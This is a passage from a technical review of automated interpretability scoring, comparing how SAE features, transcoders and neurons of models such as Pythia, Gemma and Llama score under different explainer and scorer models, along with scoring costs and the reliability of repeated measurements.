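Paulo and colleagues later scored SAE features and neurons from two models of nearly the same size, again with one evaluator. Most of the SAEs took the residual stream as input, which is the running total of vectors that each layer reads from and adds to. The others took the output of an MLP, the part of a layer that contains the neurons. For the neurons, they counted only the 32 or 256 most active on each token.

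| Median score | Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing | Gemma 2 9B, detection | Llama 3.1 8B, fuzzing | Llama 3.1 8B, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 262,000 features | | | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SAE with 262,000 features, MLP output | | | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 | | |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 | | |
| Neurons, top 32 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, top 256 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

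Llama is easier to explain than Gemma by 0.05 on fuzzing and 0.09 on detection when measured on the largest SAEs, but Gemma is easier by 0.07 and 0.06 when measured on the top 32 neurons. The difference in model size is far too small to account for either gap, and it could not account for both because they are in opposite directions.

Dictionary width (the number of features in the SAE) accounts for some of the variation. Going from 16,000 to 131,000 features raised Gemma's scores by 0.03 and 0.04, or about 0.01 for each doubling. Llama's SAE was twice as wide as Gemma's widest, which would raise its scores by only about 0.01. Llama's width is uncertain, though, because the paper's appendix lists its SAEs as having 65,000 features.

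The SAEs were also trained on different text. EleutherAI trained the Llama SAEs on the same dataset that supplied the scoring passages, whereas Google trained the Gemma SAEs on something else. When Paulo and colleagues scored Gemma features on the Pile, which is closer to the Gemma SAEs' training data, the median detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.76. Most of Llama's lead on detection remains unexplained, and could come from the subject models themselves or from other differences in how the two groups built their SAEs. Because two models of similar size differed by 0.09 here, a similar gap between a small and a large model is weak evidence about the effect of size unless the same people built both models' SAEs in the same way.

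### Scores within the Pythia and Gemma families

EleutherAI trained the Pythia family of open models on the same data at many sizes, so comparing them removes some of these differences. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had an expansion factor of 64 and allowed 32 active features per token. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations. Fuzzing AUC rose with the size of the subject model.

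Heap and colleagues suspect that the wider dictionaries caused the rise. Because the expansion factor was fixed, the dictionary grew with the size of the model's vectors, from about 33,000 features for the smallest Pythia to about 262,000 for the largest. Features in a wider dictionary can be more specific, and text that activates a specific feature is easier to tell apart from random text. Scores also rose with size in networks with randomised weights, so a rise can occur even when the larger model has learned nothing.

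*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with skip transcoders on four small models, using Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output.

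| Subject model | Features | SAE, fuzzing | SAE, simulation | Skip transcoder, fuzzing | Skip transcoder, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 33,000 | 0.746 | 0.28 | 0.864 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 410M | 66,000 | 0.784 | 0.35 | 0.895 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,000 | 0.772 | 0.34 | 0.857 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,000 | 0.805 | 0.35 | 0.846 | 0.44 |

Between the two Pythia models, every score rises with size, but the dictionary also doubles. The number of active features matters about as much: allowing 64 per token instead of 32 in the SAE for Pythia 160M lowered its fuzzing score by 0.028, compared with the 0.038 gained by moving to Pythia 410M. (The simulation scores come from only 50 features per model, so small differences in those columns mean little.)

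The ranking of the four models depends on the type of unit. Gemma 2 2B has the highest fuzzing score with an SAE and the lowest with a skip transcoder. With the same evaluator, it scores 0.06 higher than Pythia 160M with an SAE and 0.02 lower with a skip transcoder, so the larger model could seem easier or harder to explain. The researchers also drew the passages from different sources, using the Pile for Pythia and FineWeb, a collection of web text, for the other two models.

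The most useful comparison is in an appendix to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of eight models, using the same text and settings. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation vector had dimensions, so the number of features grew from about 3,000 for Pythia 160M to about 16,000 for Pythia 6.9B. They scored 100 random features per model with a form of detection, first with Qwen2.5 32B explaining and Mistral Small 24B scoring, then with the roles swapped. They also used a harder version of the test, in which the passages that left the feature inactive were ones that activated a similar feature.

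| Mean AUC, random features | Qwen explains, ordinary test | Mistral explains, ordinary test | Qwen explains, harder test | Mistral explains, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.723 | 0.704 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.773 | 0.734 | 0.668 | 0.665 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.786 | 0.708 | 0.705 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.777 | 0.675 | 0.675 |

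In the Pythia family, scores rise with model size in all four columns. On the ordinary test, they rise by 0.089 from the smallest to the largest model with one evaluator and by 0.087 with the other, so swapping the roles of Qwen and Mistral hardly changed the comparison. However, the two models are of similar strength, and a much stronger evaluator could still produce a different gap.

Heap and colleagues suspected that larger models score higher because specific features are easy to tell from random text. If that were the only reason, the rise in scores should vanish on the harder test, where the inactive passages resemble the active ones. Instead, it shrinks to 0.059 with Qwen as the explainer and 0.075 with Mistral, so easy inactive passages probably explain only part of the rise.

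Scores do not rise with model size for Gemma. The 2B and 9B models score about the same on the ordinary test, and the 9B model scores about 0.03 lower on the harder test with both evaluators. Delisle and Tan report 95% intervals of between ±0.04 and ±0.07 for differences between other sets of 100 features in this experiment. The 0.03 drop could therefore be due to chance, but the rise for Pythia on the ordinary test is too large for that. Gemma's dictionary also grew less, from about 9,000 to 14,000 features, and its larger model is about four times the size of its smaller one, compared with a range of about forty times for Pythia.

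The choice of features to sample can affect scores more than any of this. Delisle and Tan also scored the 100 features whose removal did the most damage to each model's predictions. With Qwen as the explainer, the scores averaged 0.835 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.521, barely above chance, for Qwen2.5 7B. The cause was massive activations, a few unusually large values that make most of the variation in a model's activation vectors lie along one direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and the features it uses look important but are hard to describe. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with that direction removed, the scores were 0.742 for Llama and 0.722 for Qwen. A study that sampled important features from one small and one large model could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of size.

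### What to hold fixed when the model grows

None of these SAE comparisons held the number of features constant. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) shows that this is possible by using SAEs with 16,384 features for Gemma 3 models of 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, though it studies whether existing labels still fit when the text changes language or wording. Layers are easier to match than feature counts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), whose subject models include Gemma 3 at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, samples features at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth.

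Fixing the number of features also introduces a bias. If a larger model represents more things, dividing them among 16,384 features is likely to make each feature broader and harder to describe. Fixing the expansion factor instead gives the larger model more features, which may be narrower and easier to describe. It would be better to train SAEs of several widths for each subject model and compare the scores at each width. If the larger model scored consistently lower or consistently higher, the conclusion would not depend on an arbitrary choice of width. The number of active features should also be varied, because it had a large effect on the scores for Pythia 160M.

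Larger models may mix more purposes into each neuron, which SAEs then separate. This would explain why scores fall for neurons but rise for SAE features. Wider dictionaries could also have raised the feature scores by themselves. Measuring neurons and features in the same Pythia models with one evaluator, at several dictionary widths, would help decide between these explanations.

### Human judges and vision models

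Using people as evaluators also avoids the weaknesses of a language model in that role. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested how well people could interpret 767 units from nine vision models. They collected more than 130,000 responses, about 170 per unit, and found no effect of model size or dataset size on interpretability. None of the modern models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, an image classifier from almost a decade earlier, and the latest models seemed harder to interpret than some older ones.

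This result makes it less likely that units become easier to understand simply because models get better, but it doesn't show that size makes them harder to understand. With only nine models, which also differed in architecture, the study could have missed a moderate trend in either direction. If a unit in a large model responds to something subtle, human judges may miss it, just as a weak explainer would. The result also comes from vision models, and neurons in language models could behave differently.

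### Models trained to use named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the most optimistic claim about size. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which builds Steerling, an 8-billion-parameter language model designed to be interpretable, and so has a commercial interest in showing that such models improve with scale. The company's *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents the result as contradicting the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret.

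These models differ from the ones above because the concepts have names before training starts. The researchers labelled the training text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. They then added a module that splits the model's internal vector $h$ into three parts,

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\hat{k}$ is built from the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ from unnamed ones that the model finds for itself, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Four measures describe how well this works, and none of them is a simulation, detection or fuzzing score.

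*Concept loss* is the module's error in predicting which named concepts occur in new text. The model trains on this loss, so the loss falls with scale much as training losses usually do.

*Concept independence loss* asks whether the named and unnamed parts carry overlapping information. With the values of $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ for $n$ tokens in the rows of two matrices $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, after subtracting the averages, it is

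$$\frac{\lVert \Psi^{T}\Phi \rVert_F^2}{d^2(n-1)} ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and the numerator adds up the squares of all the entries. The model trains on this too. Because the formula uses covariances instead of correlations, halving every number in both parts would divide the loss by 16 without making them any more independent. Part of a trend with size could therefore come from the magnitudes of the vectors.

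*Concept contribution* is the share of each prediction that passes through $\hat{k}$ or $\hat{u}$ and not through $\varepsilon$. It counts the unnamed concepts in full, so a high value doesn't mean people can read the reasons for a prediction. Madsen and colleagues note that removing $\varepsilon$ would raise this measure to 1 by construction. They kept $\varepsilon$ because removing it made the model less capable.

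*Known concept alignment* is closest to automated interpretability. For each named concept, the researchers list the tokens that its direction promotes most strongly in the output, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens match the concept's name and description. No training loss directly rewards this match. However, the language model is given only the promoted tokens to rate, and it does not predict when the concept is active.

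Madsen and colleagues trained models across three orders of magnitude of compute, and all four measures improved. Curves based on compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variance between models. Separate terms for the number of parameters and the number of training tokens raised this to between 62% and 94%. Larger models did better mainly on concept loss and independence loss, while more training text mainly improved alignment. The researchers then used the curves from small models to predict the results for Steerling:

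| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Independence loss was better than the prediction from compute, but two and a half times as high as the 0.62 predicted by the more detailed curve. The statement in Guide Labs' post that it was better than predicted is therefore true only of the prediction from compute. During Steerling's main training run, independence loss rose sharply in the final third, to about 2.7, which Madsen and colleagues attribute mainly to the training schedule. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and then settled at a lower level, although training continued on far more text.

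The fixed library also favours larger models. The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4% in Steerling. A small model has to fit 33,000 concepts into short vectors, where their directions overlap. Guide Labs suggests that larger models do better because they have more room. An SAE with a fixed number of features could have the opposite bias, since it would have to cover more material in a larger model.

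These measures suggest that the effect of size depends on how a model is trained. OpenAI had already found a hint of this in 2023, when training models with different activation functions improved the scores of their neurons' explanations. But the measures don't test whether an explainer could work out what an ordinary model's neurons do, so they can't refute the finding of Bills and colleagues.

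## Which evaluators published studies have used

Few studies set out to measure how the evaluator affects a score. Most apply one explainer and one scorer to every unit and report the average scores, which readers then compare across papers. These comparisons are less reliable because researchers have not settled on one evaluator.

The table lists ten studies by date, eight of which are described above. One of the other two is the 2024 work on JumpReLU SAEs, a type of SAE in which each feature has its own activation threshold. The other is *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), in which Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues trained very small language models on simple children's stories. During training, they let only the few most relevant neurons in each layer pass on their activations, to see whether this made the neurons easier to explain.

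| Year | Study | Subject models | Units | Explainer | Scorer | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Simulation |
| 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia 70M | SAE features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Simulation |
| 2024 | EleutherAI | GPT-2, Llama 3 8B | SAE features | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | Detection, fuzzing |
| 2024 | JumpReLU study | Gemma 2 9B | SAE features | Gemini Flash | Gemini Flash | Simulation |
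| 2024 | Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neurons | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | Simulation |
| 2025 | Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features, neurons | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Detection, fuzzing, simulation |
| 2025 | Heap and colleagues | Pythia 70M to 6.9B | SAE features | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Fuzzing |
| 2025 | Ferrao and colleagues | Two models of about 3M | Neurons | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | Simulation |
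| 2026 | van der Ben and colleagues | Pythia 160M, Apertus 8B | SAE features | Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | Detection, fuzzing, simulation |
| 2026 | Delisle and Tan | Pythia, Gemma 2 and others | SAE features | Qwen2.5 32B or Mistral Small 24B | The other of the two | Detection |

Half of these ten studies used company-hosted models, and the other half used models with published weights. In six of the ten, the same model served as both explainer and scorer, so any two of those six usually differ in both.

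### Reading a trend across the table

Between 2023 and 2024, the largest subject model in the table went from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to Gemma 2 9B. Over the same period, the studies stopped using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as evaluators, SAE features became the usual unit, and EleutherAI introduced detection and fuzzing. Comparisons between a 2023 average and a later one therefore span at least four changes.

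After 2024, the subject models stopped getting larger. Researchers kept using models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, and often much smaller ones. The evaluators kept changing, but later papers did not always use stronger ones. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model when Bills and colleagues used it, whereas van der Ben and colleagues describe both of their explainers as small, efficient models below the frontier tier of their families.

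The simulation scores give an idea of how much these differences matter. Three of the studies report averages for subject models of nearly the same size:

- Paulo and colleagues found a median of 0.29 for features of Gemma 2 9B.
- Choi and colleagues found a mean of 0.61 for 100 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.
- Van der Ben and colleagues found a mean of 0.67 for features of Apertus 8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with Gemini Flash in both roles.

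The size of the subject model can't explain a spread of 0.38 between studies whose models had 8 and 9 billion parameters. In the same experiment, van der Ben and colleagues found a mean of 0.74 for Pythia 160M, so a fiftyfold increase in size, to 8 billion parameters, changed the mean by only 0.07.

Not all of that spread comes from the evaluators. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their score as the usual token-level correlation, but the prompt they print is for Gemini Flash to give one number per text. If they scored the features with that prompt, the simulator's task was much easier, closer to a graded form of detection, and the 0.67 and the 0.29 are different measures with the same name.

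Bills and colleagues found within a single study that neurons in larger models score lower, and comparing scores from two other studies adds very little to that evidence. Ferrao and colleagues found a mean simulation score of 0.41 for the neurons of their ordinary 3-million-parameter model, while Atkinson and Feucht give 0.147 for one layer of GPT-2 XL, which is about 500 times as large. These scores are consistent with the finding, but the studies differ in more than model size. They used different evaluators (GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini), one average covers a whole model and the other a single layer, and the small model was trained only on stories with the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. Neurons trained on such text may be easy to explain whatever the size of the model.

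The studies by EleutherAI researchers and by Heap and colleagues come closest to a shared scale, because all of them used Llama 3 or 3.1 70B. However, Heap and colleagues report AUC, while Paulo and colleagues report accuracy and ran most of their experiments with a version of Llama compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which may not behave exactly like the full model.

### Papers that leave the evaluator vague

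To account for the evaluator's effect on a score, a reader has to know which models were used. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Dream 7B and LLaDA 8B, two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Their score is a form of detection. Where they describe it, they call the explainer "an LLM" and the scorer "a separate judge LLM", and leave the details to an appendix. A reader would need the names of both models to compare how easy these features are to explain with the results of Paulo and colleagues.

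The name "Gemini Flash" is also ambiguous. It appears in the table for both 2024 and 2026, and Google has released several models under that name. Van der Ben and colleagues cite the 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 but don't give a version number when they describe their set-up.

They also propose a checklist of what every paper should report: the text corpus, how the researchers chose the examples, the number of random draws, the name and version of the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. The scorer is missing from the list. This is presumably because each item corresponds to something that they varied, and they kept the scorer fixed. Their own survey of earlier work cites evidence that a smaller scorer lowers detection and fuzzing scores, so the name and version of the scorer ought to be on the list as well. (The survey's evidence on the size of the explainer and scorer comes from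 just two papers, by Paulo and colleagues and by Puri and colleagues. A lot rests on those two.)

### Token probabilities

Cunningham and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 as their simulator only because OpenAI's public service did not return GPT-4's token probabilities. They could still use GPT-4 as the explainer because that role requires only the model's text output.

The same obstacle prevents one-pass simulation with the best closed models. Researchers can either run an open model locally in one pass or pay a closed model to write out its predictions token by token, and the difference in price is large.

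### What scoring costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each feature on 100 passages. The last two columns give their prices for 100,000 features.

| Score | Tokens read per feature | Tokens written per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, one pass | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
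| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The Llama figures work out at about $0.34 per million tokens. The Claude figures correspond to $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so the token-by-token method, which produces long answers, costs much more with Claude. One-pass simulation needs probabilities that aren't available for Claude, so the $31,500 price for that combination is hypothetical. None of the estimates include the savings from caching, where a provider charges less for text repeated across prompts. For fuzzing, 14,200 of the 19,600 tokens could be cached.

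Scoring costs much more than writing explanations. Paulo and colleagues say that explaining a million features with Llama 70B costs $200. That looks low, because 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each would cost about $440 per million features at the token price above. Fuzzing a million features would cost $6,760, far more than either figure, so a researcher on a tight budget saves most by choosing a cheaper scorer.

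These prices matter a great deal for labeling every feature of an SAE, but less for comparing subject models, where a few hundred units from each is enough. At the prices in the table, token-by-token simulation with Claude costs $2.19 per feature, so simulating 300 features from each of eight models would cost about $5,300. Fuzzing the same 2,400 features with Claude would cost about $150. Most research groups could afford to repeat such a comparison with a second scorer.

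Budget can limit which models a study scores, as well as which evaluator it uses. Ferrao and colleagues trained eight versions of their self-ablating model but scored the neurons of only one, citing limited money and time. They scored every neuron in that version. Scoring a random sample of neurons from each of the eight would have cost less per model and shown whether the result held for more than one version.

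### Models that disappear

Researchers who want to repeat an old measurement may find that a company has withdrawn the evaluator, as Chen did with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They then can't score new units on the old scale, and to compare old and new subject models, they have to use a different evaluator or rely on published numbers.

Open weights avoid this, but an open evaluator kept for continuity falls further behind the best available models over time. By late 2026, Llama 3.1 70B is old and fairly weak, so a low score from it is poor evidence that a unit is hard to explain.

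Van der Ben and colleagues tested two closed explainers because they considered these the most common practical choice. If they are right, much of the literature depends on models that may not be available to anyone who wants to check it.

### Evaluator changes beside the gaps that papers interpret

The next table compares how much scores change when the evaluator changes with score differences that researchers have treated as findings. The first three rows show the same units scored with different evaluators. In the other rows, the evaluator stays the same.

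| What changes | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: Llama 8B to Llama 70B | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Scorer: Llama 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Simulator: fine-tuned Llama 8B to prompted Llama 70B | | | −0.23 |
| SAE input: MLP output to residual stream, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.02 | +0.04 | |
| Dictionary: 16,000 to 131,000 features, Gemma 2 9B | +0.03 | +0.04 | |
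| Training: ordinary to self-ablating | | | +0.05 |
| Units: neurons to SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | +0.14 | +0.15 | |
| Units: neurons to SAE features, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.26 | +0.30 | |

The third row comes from Choi and colleagues and the sixth from Ferrao and colleagues. The rest come from Paulo and colleagues, whose neuron scores in the table cover only the 32 most active neurons on each token. The first row uses "evaluator" instead of "scorer" because, as explained earlier, Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing and detection figures for Llama 8B may reflect its work as explainer, scorer, or both.

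With Llama 70B as both explainer and scorer, the 16,000-feature SAE scored 0.73 on fuzzing and 0.70 on detection, while the 131,000-feature SAE scored 0.76 and 0.74. With Llama 8B, the wider SAE scored 0.70 on both. The gain from widening the dictionary was therefore half the size of the gain from changing Llama 8B to Llama 70B on fuzzing, and the same size on detection. This doesn't matter within one study that scores both dictionaries with the same evaluator, but it matters a great deal across studies. If one paper had reported the narrow SAE with Llama 70B and another the wide SAE with Llama 8B, a reader would have concluded that widening the dictionary lowers fuzzing scores and has no effect on detection scores.

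Differences between evaluators may help explain why three groups reached different conclusions about the effect of dictionary width. Cunningham and colleagues, using GPT-4 to explain and GPT-3.5 to simulate, found features about equally interpretable at every width they tried, including dictionaries with fewer features than the activation vector has dimensions. Paulo and colleagues found higher scores for the wider dictionary. According to the survey by van der Ben and colleagues, Puri and colleagues found lower scores for the wider dictionary. However, the studies also used different subject models, SAEs and scores, and the effects are small (0.03 or 0.04), so it is impossible to tell from the published averages which difference is responsible.

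### Which comparisons survive

The advantage of SAE features over neurons is much larger, and it persists even when the features are given the worse evaluator. The wide SAE for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70 on both fuzzing and detection with Llama 8B, while the neurons scored 0.62 on fuzzing and 0.59 on detection with Llama 70B.

A harsher test assumes that the figures for Llama 8B reflect only one of its two roles, and that weakening the other would lower scores by the same amount again. The features' scores would then drop by 0.12 on fuzzing and 0.08 on detection, to 0.64 and 0.66. For Gemma, their lead would nearly vanish on fuzzing and shrink to 0.07 on detection. For Llama 3.1 8B, the features lead by 0.26 on fuzzing and 0.30 on detection, so most of the lead would remain.

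Cunningham and colleagues, using a quite different evaluator, also report that many of their SAE features were more interpretable than neurons in the MLP layers of a very small model, although their SAEs for those layers also contained many features that never activated. The two results agree even though the evaluators have little in common, the kinds of score differ, and one subject model is over a hundred times larger than the other.

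Both evaluators, though, allow only one short explanation per unit. Neurons with several unrelated purposes score badly under this limit, but a much stronger explainer might fit those purposes into a sentence or two. That would raise neurons' scores more than those of features, which usually have a single purpose. The gap between features and neurons persists when Llama 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces Llama 8B, but this doesn't guarantee that it would persist with far stronger models.

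By the same reasoning, skip transcoders would still outscore SAEs on Pythia 160M if the evaluator changed, where their lead on fuzzing is 0.12, but not on Gemma 2 2B, where it is 0.04.

Simulation scores are the least safe to compare across papers. Choi and colleagues found that changing only the simulator lowered the average score by 0.23. Their 0.61 for neurons is also more than twice the 0.29 that Paulo and colleagues report for SAE features. Taken at face value, that difference would contradict the best-supported result in the table above. Ferrao and colleagues report a gap of 0.05 between their two models, which is meaningful only because GPT-4o mini scored both. A gap that small would be undetectable in any comparison with another paper's neurons.

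Most comparisons of published average scores between subject models of different sizes are unreliable when the studies used different evaluators. Within single studies, the measured gaps between sizes are mostly below 0.1, and a change of evaluator could easily produce or hide a gap that small.

Van der Ben and colleagues scored both a small and a large subject model with two explainers, which few studies have done. The small model scored higher with both. With Gemini Flash explaining, the mean simulation score was 0.740 for Pythia 160M and 0.672 for Apertus 8B, a gap of 0.068. With GPT-4o mini explaining, the means were 0.753 and 0.709, a gap of 0.044. Switching to GPT-4o mini raised the larger model's score by more, which is the direction one would worry about, but with roughly 260 features per model, the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance.

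## How much of a score comes from the evaluator, the test items and chance

Changing the explainer narrowed the gap between Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B from 0.068 to 0.044. Judging a change that small requires knowing how much scores vary for other reasons, such as a different choice of test passages, and how high a score can get when the explanation plays no part.

### Agreement between repeated scores

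Van der Ben and colleagues measured how well a feature's score holds up with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures lasting differences between features, and the second measures how much one feature's score changes when the researchers repeat the measurement under changed conditions. An ICC of 1 means every feature gets the same score each time, and 0 means you can't use one score to predict the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor.

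For example, suppose features differ in their average scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, and changing the explainer makes each feature's score vary around that feature's average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ICC is then $0.04/(0.04+0.01) = 0.8$. In the version used for explainers, a uniform shift also counts as disagreement. If a new explainer added exactly 0.12 to every score, as in the additive case earlier, the order of the features would not change, but the ICC would be $0.04/(0.04+0.0072) \approx 0.85$.

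Van der Ben and colleagues changed one thing at a time, using 100 to 267 features per condition. They used four text collections (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code). From the hundred passages that activated each feature most, they drew five random sets of ten. They used two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, and had each explanation reworded three times.

| ICC when this changes | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
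|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.860 | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.926 | 0.240 | 0.267 |
| Explainer | 0.568 | 0.435 | 0.747 | 0.846 | 0.295 | 0.129 |
| Text collection | 0.028 | 0.155 | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.076 | 0.018 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.021 | −0.049 | 0.178 | 0.071 | 0.349 | 0.162 |

Detection scores stay fairly stable when the explainer changes, more so than simulation scores. The simulation figures for the two subject models have wide, overlapping 95% intervals (0.36 to 0.73 for Pythia, 0.25 to 0.62 for Apertus), so they don't show that the explainer matters more for the larger model.

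These figures compare two explainers that the researchers considered broadly comparable and expected to differ little, so they don't show the effect of replacing a weak explainer with a strong one. Switching from GPT-4o mini to one of the best models of late 2026 could change the scores much more. Gemini Flash also did all the scoring, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of changing the scorer. In the work of Paulo and colleagues, changing the scorer affected simulation scores more than changing the explainer did.

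The two explainers largely disagreed about which features ranked highest. On Pythia, the published overlap works out to one shared feature between their top tens for detection and four for simulation. Chance would give 0.4. The detection overlap is surprisingly low given an ICC of 0.747, and ties may be the reason. With ten active and ten inactive passages, detection scores move in steps of 0.05, and the standard deviation across features was only about 0.05, so many features must have had the same score and the choice of top ten was partly arbitrary.

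The fuzzing row also needs caution, because its results may reflect this particular set-up more than fuzzing in general. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every condition, but their average fuzzing scores were about 0.55 for Pythia and 0.52 for Apertus, with chance at 0.5. If hardly any feature scores above chance, there are few lasting differences between features to detect, and the ICC has to be low. Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of 0.76 with Llama 70B.

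The paper also divides the variation in scores among its sources. For simulation, the explainer accounts for 5% on both models, the random draw for about half, and the text collection for nearly 40%. For detection the explainer's share is 11% on Pythia and 9% on Apertus. These shares compare the sources with one another and leave out the differences between features. They also depend on how different the chosen conditions were: the four text collections ranged from encyclopedia articles to program code, while the two explainers were alike by design. So the small share for the explainer is no reason to think that explainers matter little. (The headline finding, that such choices outweigh the type of SAE, holds for all the sources added together. Taken singly, the type of SAE accounted for 15% of the variation in detection on Apertus, more than the explainer did.)

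In a side experiment, Van der Ben and colleagues limited both explainers to ten words. Simulation scores fell for Apertus 8B and barely changed for Pythia 160M, so the limit widened the gap between the larger and smaller subject models. This would be expected if the larger model's features take more words to describe. But the experiment included only one model of each size, and their SAEs differ in width, so size may not be the reason.

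### Five draws that moved every feature together

The near-zero simulation figures for random draws look alarming because neither the feature nor the evaluator changed. For example, Pythia feature 2208 responds to algebra. Gemini Flash described it in nearly the same words in all five draws ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions"), but the feature's simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177. Its detection score was 0.650 every time.

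Part of this is probably because the tests are very short. If Gemini Flash gave one number per passage, as the printed prompt specifies, each simulation score is a correlation over perhaps ten or twenty pairs of numbers. Correlations over $n$ pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.33 for ten pairs and 0.23 for twenty. Within each draw, the scores of different features had standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.35, so chance alone could produce most of that spread. Scores should vary less by chance when the simulator predicts hundreds of tokens per feature, though how much less depends on how many of those tokens activate the feature.

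Noise of that kind averages out. Over 239 Pythia features, it should move the mean by about 0.02 from one draw to the next. The actual means moved far more, and they moved in step for the two subject models:

| Mean simulation score | Pythia 160M | Apertus 8B | Large minus small |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 0.206 | 0.151 | −0.055 |
| Second draw | 0.273 | 0.205 | −0.068 |
| Third draw | 0.522 | 0.459 | −0.063 |
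| Fourth draw | 0.081 | 0.085 | +0.004 |
| Fifth draw | −0.124 | −0.128 | −0.004 |

Something must have differed between the draws for all features at once. A shared random seed could explain this. If the fifth draw picked the same ranks out of the top hundred for every feature and listed them in the same order, any bias in the scorer, such as giving higher numbers to earlier passages, would push every score in the same direction. The mean detection scores for Pythia are consistent with this explanation, since they stayed between 0.611 and 0.629, and detection doesn't depend on how strongly the active passages activate the feature.

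The shared shift also lowers the ICC. Based on the published means and standard deviations, removing the shift would raise the ICC from −0.02 to roughly 0.12 for Pythia and from −0.05 to roughly 0.04 for Apertus, both of which are still poor.

For comparing subject models, the table is more encouraging than the ICC. Scores ranged over 0.65 between draws, but the gap between the two models ranged over only 0.07, because their scores rose and fell together. In the two draws where the gap vanished, the scores were so close to zero or below it that the test was measuring very little. Comparing the models on different draws would have been badly misleading. Comparing Pythia on the third draw with Apertus on the fifth, for example, gives a gap of −0.65, about ten times the gap within the first three draws and far more than any change of evaluator has produced.

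### Scores earned by counting marks

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chen used Neuronpedia's stored results for 500 features of GPT-2 small to examine how well fuzzing items can be answered without looking at the explanation.

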